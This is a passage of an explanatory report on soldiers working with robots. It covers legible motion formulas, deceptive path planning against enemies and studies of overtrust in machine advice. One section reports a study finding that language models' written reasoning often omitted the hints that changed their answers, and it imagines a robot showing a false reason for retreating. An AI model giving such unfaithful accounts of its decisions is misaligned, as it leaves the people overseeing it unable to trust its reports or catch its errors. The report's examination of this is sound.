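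Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics in full. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. If C is the cost that an observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path, then

predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

The cheapest path gets the highest score. For legibility, the observer has seen the robot go from its start S to its current position Q and asks how likely each goal G is:

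P(G | path from S to Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from Q, P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal becomes less likely if the path so far would be a wasteful way of getting there. The legibility of a whole path that takes time T is the average probability of the true goal G* along the way:

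legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, so that early moments count more than late ones.

As an example, take a robot that starts at the point (0, 0) and could enter either of two doors at (−2, 10) and (2, 10), measured in metres. It intends to use the right-hand door, and the soldiers watching think the two equally likely. The cost is path length, as in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020). Since both doors are equally far from the start, the formula simplifies to

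odds of right door against left = exp(distance left to the left door − distance left to the right door)

After 5 metres on the direct path, the robot is 5.20 metres from the right door and 5.90 from the left. The difference is 0.71, which gives the right door a probability of 0.67. If the robot sets off 30 degrees right of straight ahead, after 5 metres it is 5.69 metres from the right door and 7.24 from the left, and the probability is 0.82. Turning towards the door from there makes the whole journey 0.49 metres longer than the direct path.

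On the direct path, the soldiers would not reach the same confidence until the robot had gone 7.3 metres. At one metre a second, they therefore reach it 2.3 seconds sooner if the robot takes the detour, which delays the robot by half a second. That delay is worthwhile for a section with four seconds to act. But the detour is less predictable, with a score about 61 per cent of the direct path's, and a soldier who already knew which door the robot was heading for might wonder why it had swerved.

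The probabilities depend on how strongly observers expect efficiency. If they gave each extra metre twice as much weight, the direct path would give 0.80 and the detour 0.96. The probabilities depend even more on what observers know beforehand. If the commander had told her soldiers that the robot would probably use the right door, and they put the chance at 90 per cent, then with the original weighting they would be 95 per cent sure after 5 metres on the direct path. A sentence in a briefing an hour earlier would make them more certain than the detour would, and would take no time at the door.

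Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some people stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Their score, which combined speed and accuracy, averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones. Others imagined the movement beforehand, then rated how well the video matched. On average, they rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both effects were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2 per cent of the variation.

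The robot, HERB, was an exception, because people did not find its supposedly predictable movement any more expected than its legible one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five newcomers what they would expect HERB to do, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A robot designed to move efficiently may still surprise soldiers who have a different idea of which movements are easy for it.

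Exaggeration also stops helping beyond a certain point. In a second experiment, with 297 people, scores rose at first as the planner made the dot's path more roundabout, then levelled off. In a follow-up, people who saw half of the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw half of a moderate one, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. Soldiers might similarly mistake a robot's elaborate detour for a navigation fault.

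All the participants watched slowed-down videos. In the second experiment the videos lasted 28 seconds, seven times as long as the commander has to decide. The results therefore show that legible paths are easier to interpret, but not that soldiers could interpret them at full speed under fire. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later work in which legible motion also increased people's trust and sense of safety. As with the Turtlebot and TIAGo, trusting a robot and feeling safe around it are not evidence that it is going through the right door.

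### The cleverer robot has more to explain

A robot that follows a drill always responds to the same trigger in the same way. For example, it might leave the building whenever it finds a cable on the floor. A robot with a planner could also consider its battery charge, its radio signal, the smoke in the hall and the positions of other robots, then choose whatever seems best. It might step over the cable at one door and go round to the rear entrance at the next.

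Soldiers can learn the drill after seeing it a few times, but the planner takes longer to learn, even if each of its five inputs can take only two values. Those inputs have 32 possible combinations, and a section that trained at 32 doors, with each combination equally likely at every door, would on average see only about 20 of them. Many planners have far more inputs.

The planner also has more to report. Describing the state of all five inputs takes 5 bits, while reporting whether a cable is present takes 1. Soldiers don't need every input each time, but they can't tell in advance which one will be decisive, so a two-colour light is no longer enough and the designer has to use written sentences again. Greater flexibility therefore reduces predictability and increases the need for transparency when soldiers have no time for it.

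A better robot can therefore make a worse team. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the drill is the right choice at 80 per cent of doors and the planner is right at 90 per cent. The section foresees the drill 95 per cent of the time and the planner 60 per cent. Whenever the robot surprises the soldiers, half of its otherwise good actions fail because they are in the wrong place. The team succeeds at

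0.80 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.5) = 78 per cent of doors with the drill, and

0.90 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.5) = 72 per cent with the planner.

The planner does better than the drill if surprise spoils fewer than about 31 per cent of the planner's good actions. This will often be true when the robot works alone or when the soldiers have a minute to adjust. At a doorway under fire, the drill is probably the better choice.

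Experience with the planner would narrow the gap. In preliminary results from Dragan and Srinivasa, people became better at anticipating a robot's motion after watching it, though familiarity helped much less when the motion was unnatural.

Designers can also compromise by letting the planner choose freely among a few named actions, such as enter, hold, withdraw and go round. Four actions need only a 2-bit signal. Soldiers can't predict which action the robot will choose, but they can learn all four in training and recognise each in about 0.6 seconds. The drawback is that the robot can't take any other action, even when one might work better.

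### When the stated reason is not the cause

So far, the robot's explanations have been true. The rule-based planner with the low battery could display the rule that made the robot turn. A neural network has no such rule to display, so its designers may add a second program that produces a plausible explanation of the decision, but that explanation may be wrong.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning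 that mentioned it.

Both models date from early 2025 and neither was driving a robot, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a military machine would do. The experiment does show that a system can give a detailed, coherent reason that omits what tipped the decision. The researchers could detect the omission because they had planted the hint themselves and could ask each question with and without it. A commander cannot repeat the robot's decision at the doorway with the mirror removed.

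Suppose the robot turned back because of glare from a mirror, but its screen shows a possible wire as the reason. The commander spends 3 seconds reading and then looks for a wire that isn't there. If she can't see one in the dim hall, she may conclude that it is too thin to see. The false reason has made her less likely to catch the mistake than if the robot had shown nothing.

Misleading explanations change the break-even calculation. If the explanation is accurate for half of the robot's errors, soldiers might catch 60 per cent of those. If it is misleading for the other half and they catch only 10 per cent of those, they catch 35 per cent overall. The gain over the original 20 per cent prevents harm in only 1.5 per cent of cases, instead of 4 per cent. Misleading explanations are less of a problem for soldiers who learned about the robot's trouble with mirrors by watching it.

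### The enemy can watch too

Anything that helps soldiers predict or interpret a robot could also help an enemy. If the robot never enters a doorway with a cable on the floor, knowing this is useful to the soldiers only until someone in the building learns it too. The enemy can then use a few metres of old cable to keep the robot out of any room they choose.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, studied a version of this problem in simulation. An agent crossed a grid many times while trying to conceal its destination. The observer guessed the goal after seeing only the first part of each route, then saw the full route and the true goal and updated its model. Existing methods of deception became much less effective as the observer learned. An agent that adjusted only after the observer had improved kept falling behind, so Cao and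 colleagues trained theirs to anticipate how the observer would learn. After every run, their agent was told what the observer had guessed, which few armies could find out about an enemy. It is more realistic to assume that the observer learns the true goal, because an enemy watching a robot can see where it goes.

Varying the robot's routes would make them harder for an enemy to predict, but also harder for the soldiers who had learned them. The robot can inform its own side without informing the enemy only if the two groups know or see different things. The planner in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) relies on such a difference, so it requires a model of what each side can perceive.

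In their example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Two of the four are at factory A and two are at factory B. A friendly observer has a database of barcodes that shows which factory each package came from. A hostile observer can't tell the packages apart, so all six pairs remain possible whichever packages the truck picks up. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friendly observer is left with four possible pairs. If it takes both from factory A, the friendly observer knows exactly which pair it is.

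Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its goal difference:

GD = (goals the enemy still considers possible − goals the friend still considers possible) ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the total number of candidate goals. Taking both packages from A scores (6 − 1)/5, or 1, the highest possible value. By the same formula, taking one from each scores 0.4. The planner can also guarantee limits. If at least k equally likely goals remain open to the enemy and at most j to the friend, a rational enemy has at most a 1/k chance of guessing right and a rational friend at least a 1/j chance.

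In harder tests, on three standard planning problems involving blocks and deliveries, the average score was between 0.24 and 0.36, some way from the ideal. Kulkarni and colleagues note that an agent may have to be deliberately less clear to its friends to hide more from its enemies. Their program found no plan within 20 minutes for 7 problems out of 90. Faster computers will help, but an army would be wise to work out such plans before the robot reaches the street. The observers in the tests were mathematical models, so no person had to interpret a plan.

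The two-door example shows a possible disadvantage of clarity. In the table, the enemy starts with no idea which door the robot will use. The commander has briefed her soldiers, who think there is a 90 per cent chance that it will use the right-hand door. Both the enemy and the soldiers see the first 5 metres of the robot's path.

| Robot's path to the right door | Enemy's probability for the right door | Soldiers' probability for the right door | Extra travel |
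|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.67 | 0.95 | None |
| Bends right early | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.49 m |
| Heads 30 degrees left, then turns | 0.18 | 0.66 | 2.04 m |

The early bend to the right is a poor choice here because it raises the soldiers' confidence by only 3 percentage points and the enemy's by 15. The feint to the left would deceive the enemy, but it would also make the soldiers doubt their briefing unless the commander had told them about the feint too. Soldiers who knew about it could understand a path that would confuse anyone else.

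Different lines of sight can help in the same way. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, designed a planner for observers who each see only part of the scene. The planner can make a robot's path clear where friends are watching. It can also keep the robot out of an enemy's view, or steer the robot towards a decoy where the enemy can see it. Staying visible to mislead the enemy was sometimes more effective than hiding. They define illegibility as 1 minus legibility, so if a friend and an enemy have the same view and prior beliefs, making the path clearer to the friend makes it clearer to the enemy by the same amount.

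Light and sound signals raise the same problem because the enemy can also see or hear them. Soldiers can recognise a tone in half a second, but an enemy on the other side of a wall can hear it too. A vibration in a soldier's vest is harder to intercept, though the robot has to trigger it by radio. A coded signal gives away less, even when the enemy notices it, but soldiers have to learn the code beforehand and someone has to change it when the enemy captures a robot.

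### When each makes the other better

Predictability and transparency don't always compete. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that when three doors are side by side, the most legible path to the middle one is also the most predictable, because a bend either way would suggest one of the others. When the doors are far apart, a direct path soon makes the goal obvious. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports that predictable and legible motion both improved people's performance and comfort when they worked alongside a robot.

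People's ratings of predictability and explainability also tend to rise and fall together. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a 26-item transparency questionnaire with 1,223 participants. The answers separated into illegibility, explainability and predictability, but the three were correlated, perhaps partly because people feel they can predict whatever they understand.

The usefulness of an explanation depends largely on when soldiers read it. One that takes too long to read while they are entering a building can be very useful in training, where they can spend ten minutes discussing why the robot retreated. If they read "lens dusty" after several unnecessary retreats, they learn to wipe the lens and to expect trouble in dry weather. On the next mission, they can use what they learned without reading anything. Predictability also makes transparency more useful, because soldiers can rely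 on a robot's signals only if it uses them consistently. If a red light sometimes means a threat and sometimes a software update, soldiers can't tell from the light whether they are in danger.

A display can also help people anticipate what a robot will do while it is working. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which delayed communications made it harder for operators to control a group of robots. When the display showed where each robot would be 20 seconds later, operators with the delay performed as well as those without it. The prediction gave them time to think before the robots arrived. This kind of display suits robots whose current course is a fairly reliable guide to where they will be in 20 seconds, so it worked partly because the robots were already predictable.

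Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) treat predictability and transparency as complementary in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work interdependently with people. The method requires observability, predictability and a third quality, directability. Observability means that teammates can see the relevant parts of one another's state and of what each knows about the task. Predictability means that they can rely on one another's actions when planning their own. Directability means that they can influence what the others do and accept direction in return. The designer goes through a task and asks who might need help at each step, and what a helper would have to see, foresee and control to give it.

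Their team used the method in a virtual DARPA competition, in which operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through disaster-response tasks over a restricted communications link. The team came first out of 26. The result is encouraging, but the teams differed in their software, skill and practice, so we can't tell from it how much the method contributed.

At the door, the soldiers' ability to direct the robot (its directability) depends on the veto window, the time they have to stop it. A red light that comes on half a second into the robot's turn gives them time to keep it inside while the commander looks for the wire, provided they can stop it with a practised shout of "hold". If their only control is a menu on a tablet, the light can at most help them get out of the robot's way.

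## How do people rely on machine advice when they have seconds to decide?

A red light on the robot means it has detected a threat, but the commander still has to decide whether to believe it. Psychologists have studied decisions like hers mostly with pictures on a screen. A volunteer looks at an aircraft or a stretch of ground for a few seconds or less, gives an answer, sees what a machine recommends, and can then change the answer. Researchers can easily count how often volunteers change their answers, but judging whether they were right to do so is harder because it depends on how accurate the machine was and how accurate the volunteers were without it.

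### Seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, then had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, in pictures that obscured part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be missing entirely, so that even a cadet who looked carefully could not be certain of the answer.

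After most of their first answers, the cadets saw a message with a recommendation from a teammate, which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described the teammate as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The cadets could then keep or change their answer. Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the advice was wrong about half the time, regardless of how well tested the teammate was said to be.

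In the five easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public. These percentages are low partly because the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. The algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each would have received AI advice in about 524 rounds, close to the reported total of 516. In a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice, the algorithm changed cadets' answers an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public's 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI.

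Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. Calibrated reliance also means accepting good advice, but their figures on this are hard to interpret. They count 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's as algorithm aversion, meaning that the advice was right and the person did not switch to it. This definition also covers people whose first answer was already right and who therefore had nothing to switch to. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they were counted as rejecting it in 229 of those 258 rounds, or 89 per cent. That is believable only if, in most of the 229, the cadet's first answer already matched the algorithm's.

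The same assumption gives a rough idea of how often people changed their answers for the better:

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with wrong advice (assumed to be half) | 258 | 796 |
| Changed to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Rounds with right advice (assumed to be half) | 258 | 796 |
| Changed to the right answer | 29 | 78 |

On these figures, most of the cadets' changes were improvements and most of the public's were mistakes, which supports the conclusion that the cadets were better calibrated. However, the last row would change noticeably if the split between right and wrong advice were off by even ten or twenty rounds.

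The cadets may have done better because they could recognise the aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, and guessing would give 50. People who are guessing can't tell good advice from bad, and they lose nothing by following advice that is also right half the time. The regression adjusted for practice scores, which made no significant difference. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, and skill has two opposite effects here, because skilled people are less likely to give up a right answer but have more right answers to give up.

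Other differences between the groups could also explain part of the gap. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6 per cent completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks. The members of the public were aged 25 or under, had some university education, came from nine countries and had taken the same test three years earlier. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public group. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training caused the gap.

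The cadets changed their answer more often when their teammate was described as "extensively" tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public made almost no distinction (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the teammate was human or an algorithm mattered little to either group. In this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, although a test history is sensible to consider. The result therefore shows that the cadets used what people told them about a machine, not that they could recognise its errors.

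### People who know the task are harder to sway

The comparison group came from a larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice.

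People who got all five practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. But when the advice came from highly tested human analysts, people followed it about equally often whatever their practice score. On average, people got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right with no time limit, so most had little skill of their own to weigh against the advice.

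Horowitz and Kahn combined people's factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and practical experience into one index. People in the middle of the index were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent at the bottom and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which people know enough about AI to be impressed but too little to know its limits.

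That explanation is plausible, but half the advice is right, so changing an answer is not the same as automation bias. The differences are only a few percentage points. For the soldiers at the door, the result for practice scores seems more useful. A mistaken robot is probably less likely to mislead soldiers who are good at spotting tripwires themselves, whatever they know about neural networks.

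### A robot's opinion after a glance

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people much less information. Volunteers saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a tick for enemy fighters and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and volunteers had as long as they liked to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and finally they chose whether to fire a missile.

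To get volunteers to take the task seriously, Holbrook and colleagues showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The robot introduced itself as fallible and said that the final decision was the volunteer's. It disagreed with the volunteer's first answer in half of the 12 trials, whether or not that answer was right. Volunteers did not learn during the task which answers were correct.

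The first experiment involved 135 students, who worked with either a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second involved 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
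| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's body made little difference. The students followed the physical robot no more than the projection. The online volunteers changed their answer 67.9 per cent of the time when a humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1 per cent when a box with cameras disagreed in text. People were somewhat less willing to abandon "civilian" than "enemy", so the robot's disagreement was less likely to persuade them to strike than to persuade them not to.

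Volunteers who changed their answer had been less confident in it than those who kept theirs. Among the students, confidence was about 49 out of 100 for those who changed and 66 for those who did not. The online volunteers also rated the robot's ability at the task above their own, at 3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale. If they believed this, they were right to follow the robot, since people should take the more accurate source's answer when two answers conflict, but they were mistaken in thinking the robot was accurate.

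The volunteers had few opportunities to discover that the robot was useless. If people are right 72 per cent of the time and a robot is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they should agree in about eight trials out of 12. The volunteers and this robot agreed in six. A robot that guesses is only a little over twice as likely to produce that result as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, so even a volunteer who kept careful count would have had weak evidence that the robot was guessing.

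The students changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of disagreements, which counts as overtrust in this experiment. The same rate would have been too little trust if they had worked with the robot that is right 90 per cent of the time. They would have got about 83 per cent of their answers right, which is better than the 72 per cent they managed alone but worse than the 90 per cent they would have reached by always following that robot.

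Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets and was not especially stressful. They recommend repeating the work with soldiers, police officers and others with relevant expertise. The experiment is still good evidence that an uncertain person may place a great deal of trust in a confident-sounding machine before it has shown that it is reliable.

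### After people have seen a machine fail

The volunteers might have treated the robot differently if they had seen its errors. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. An automated aid also judged whether a soldier was present. The students expected the aid to perform well, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless someone had explained why it might err.

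Feedback can also help people distinguish good machines from bad ones. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews experiments in which people learn the right answer after each decision. In one, people inspected production-line items with an aid that flagged faulty ones, then learned whether each item was faulty. Across such studies, people were more willing to trust accurate machines than inaccurate ones.

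Soldiers rarely get such prompt feedback. If the section follows the robot away from the door, nobody may ever learn whether there was a wire. But if the soldiers go in and find only a mirror, they see at once that the robot was wrong. They are therefore more likely to discover that the robot retreated unnecessarily when they ignore it than when they follow it.

People can make better use of an imperfect machine when they know its error rate. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 people decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers. A combat identification aid checks whether a target carries a working friendly transponder. If it gets no reply, it can report only "unknown", and the target might be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment.

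Wang and colleagues varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others. This suggests that a section of soldiers could benefit from hearing before a mission how often the robot's warnings are false, even though they still would not know which ones.

### Following a robot through smoke

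People in a staged fire at Georgia Tech followed a robot that they had just seen perform badly. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes the experiment, which Paul Robinette led. A robot first guided each volunteer to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. A hidden researcher was driving the robot without the volunteers' knowledge.

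The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the marked doorway they had used to come in. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

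Thirteen people is a small sample. If 80 per cent of people would follow a robot they had seen get lost, all 13 would do so about one time in 18. Still, the researchers had expected the opposite, and further trials made the result more striking. In some, an experimenter told volunteers the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the safe way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech, only obvious mistakes during the emergency itself made people question the robot.

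This has several possible explanations. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side may also have persuaded people that it would be better at handling fires than at finding meeting rooms. Some may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm during an experiment in a university building. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it did not vary how much time people had.

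Simulations produced quite different results. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found that a single failure by a robot guide significantly reduced people's trust in it. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used virtual mazes to study whether people would choose a robot's guidance in an evacuation. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

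People don't always follow a robot, even when it has made no mistakes. Robinette and Howard's *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* describes an early simulation with 15 volunteers, in which only a third followed the robot in each scenario where it acted as a guide. In a simulation described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), the robot pointed one way while a crowd of animated people went another. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot, so its directions alone did not persuade everyone.

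People do not always follow a physical robot. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites an experiment by another group in which a real robot influenced about 12 per cent of evacuees to follow it. He still describes people in emergencies as "reactive to the robot without consideration of its performance", which fits the behaviour in the smoke-filled hallway much better than the 12 per cent result. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, acknowledge that their experiments partly conflict with their theory, which ties trust to risk.

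The presence of other people may explain some of the variation. A volunteer alone in a smoky hallway had only the robot to follow, but soldiers at the door can also follow their commander or one another. If the corporal runs past the robot into the building, the others may well follow the corporal. None of these experiments tested a trained group with a leader, so they don't show how often a section would follow its robot.

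The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) quotes the Georgia Tech researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". No military robot will work perfectly, so only the second option is available. That works for faults the robot can detect, such as a lost radio link or a dead battery, but not for errors it can't detect.

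### Does less time mean more reliance?

People in the aircraft experiments changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which had shorter time limits and showed less of the aircraft. In the nine-country survey, the increase was about 3.5 percentage points after advice from the algorithm and 4.1 after advice from the human analyst. The increase might come entirely from seeing less of the aircraft, so it does not show that a shorter time limit makes people rely more on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn regarded the effect of time constraints as well established and did not set out to test it separately.

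A more direct test produced less clear results. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, while others had a highly reliable or a less reliable aid. The aid gave its advice before people inspected the image in one experiment and afterwards in another.

When the advice came first, the shorter time limit made performance worse with or without an aid. When the advice came after people had looked for themselves, the shorter limit hurt only those working without an aid. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, which suggests that they did not simply defer to it under time pressure. If they had, those with the highly reliable aid would have performed as well as the aid regardless of the time limit.

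*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) studied people solving logic puzzles with AI help. Time pressure changed how people used different kinds of help, and the effect differed between those who tended to over-rely on the AI and those who did not. An average across both groups could therefore show little change even if many people behaved differently under a deadline.

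When time is short, it can be sensible either to follow a machine's advice or to ignore it. Suppose a soldier identifies a distant vehicle correctly 65 per cent of the time after a one-second look, 75 per cent after two seconds and 85 per cent after four. An aid answers instantly and is right 75 per cent of the time. A soldier with only one second will be right more often by following the aid, while a soldier with four seconds will be right more often by relying on their own look.

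Now suppose the soldier has four seconds, but reading and checking the aid's answer takes two of them. In the remaining two seconds, the soldier can judge correctly 75 per cent of the time, the same as the aid. When they disagree, the soldier has no reason to prefer either answer, so accuracy stays at 75 per cent. Ignoring the aid and looking for the full four seconds would raise accuracy to 85 per cent. The soldier should therefore follow the aid when there is almost no time and ignore it when there is a little more, even though the aid is equally accurate in both cases.

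Relying on a machine more under time pressure is therefore automation bias only when people would have done better by relying on it less. To measure this, an experiment has to vary only the time limit and record how well people do without the machine at each limit. Rieger and Manzey come close to this design, but the aircraft and drone experiments, which are more relevant to war, do not.

People can still be swayed by a machine's advice after working with it for months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot adviser or a human one in a command-and-control simulation. They then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48.8 per cent of the cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 47.6 per cent of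 those with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

The cadets were answering a moral question with no agreed right answer, so their changes of mind are not evidence of over-reliance. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The study did not vary time pressure, but it makes it harder to argue that time pressure explains every case in which half or more of the people defer to a machine.

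### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree partly because they count changes of mind differently. Holbrook and colleagues reported them separately for trials in which the robot disagreed with the person and trials in which it agreed. The aircraft studies gave a single rate for all rounds with advice, including those in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Because the advice was right at random, it should have disagreed with people about half the time. If nobody changed an answer that the machine supported, the 23 per cent rate in the nine-country survey means that people changed their answers in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

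Kahn and colleagues report two rates for the cadets, 14 per cent in their summary statistics and 6.5 per cent in their main comparison. Doubling these rates gives a range of 13 to 28 per cent.

| Study | Time or exposure | Accuracy of the machine | How often people followed it against their own first answer or known route | Likeness to working with a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 7 or 10 s to identify an aircraft | Right half the time | 13–28% (estimate) | Low: text from an unseen teammate |
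| Horowitz and Kahn, public | 7 or 10 s to identify an aircraft | Right half the time | About 46% (estimate) | Low: text from an unseen teammate |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 0.65 s per picture, then no deadline | Random | 58% and 67% | Moderate: a robot partner, but no shared movement |
| *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* | Smoke and a fire alarm | Poor guidance beforehand for half the people | All 26 people | High: a moving robot, though untrained civilians |

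The remaining differences broadly fit the idea that people defer more when they have less evidence of their own. The cadets could compare an aircraft with three known features, and most of them were good at it. Holbrook's volunteers had only their memory of a symbol that had flashed past. The people in the hallway could see smoke but not where the fire was. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

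A machine's record also affects how closely people watch it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Most of the experiments in the table can't show this effect because their advice was right only half the time. If a robot has been right at fifty doors, soldiers have good reason to follow its advice at the next one, but also less reason to look into the hall themselves.

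It also matters whether people form their own view before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had to commit to an answer first, so they had an opinion of their own to defend. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request, because such measures have reduced over-reliance in a meal-planning task. At the door, the robot is driving back towards the commander before she has seen any of the hall. To form her own view first, she would have to look past the robot with four seconds left and her soldiers still in the street.

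## Does seeing a robot's reasons improve reliance under pressure?

If the commander can't see the hall, the robot's reasons may be her only evidence about whether its retreat is justified. Experiments on showing reasons have measured how much people say they trust the machine, how well they tell its right advice from its wrong advice, how long they take to decide, and how hard they find the work. A display can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, if the robot reports a tripwire that isn't there, a convincing explanation could raise the commander's trust and speed up her decision, but lead her to the wrong one.

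### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

The most direct test of whether reasons help under time pressure comes from the University of Western Australia. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions with help from an automated adviser. For each mission, people accepted or rejected the advice after either 25 or 12 seconds.

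With only 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and found the work harder. A more transparent display helped them use the advice more accurately, and they trusted the adviser more and found it easier to use. But the display did not reduce the harm done by the shorter time limit.

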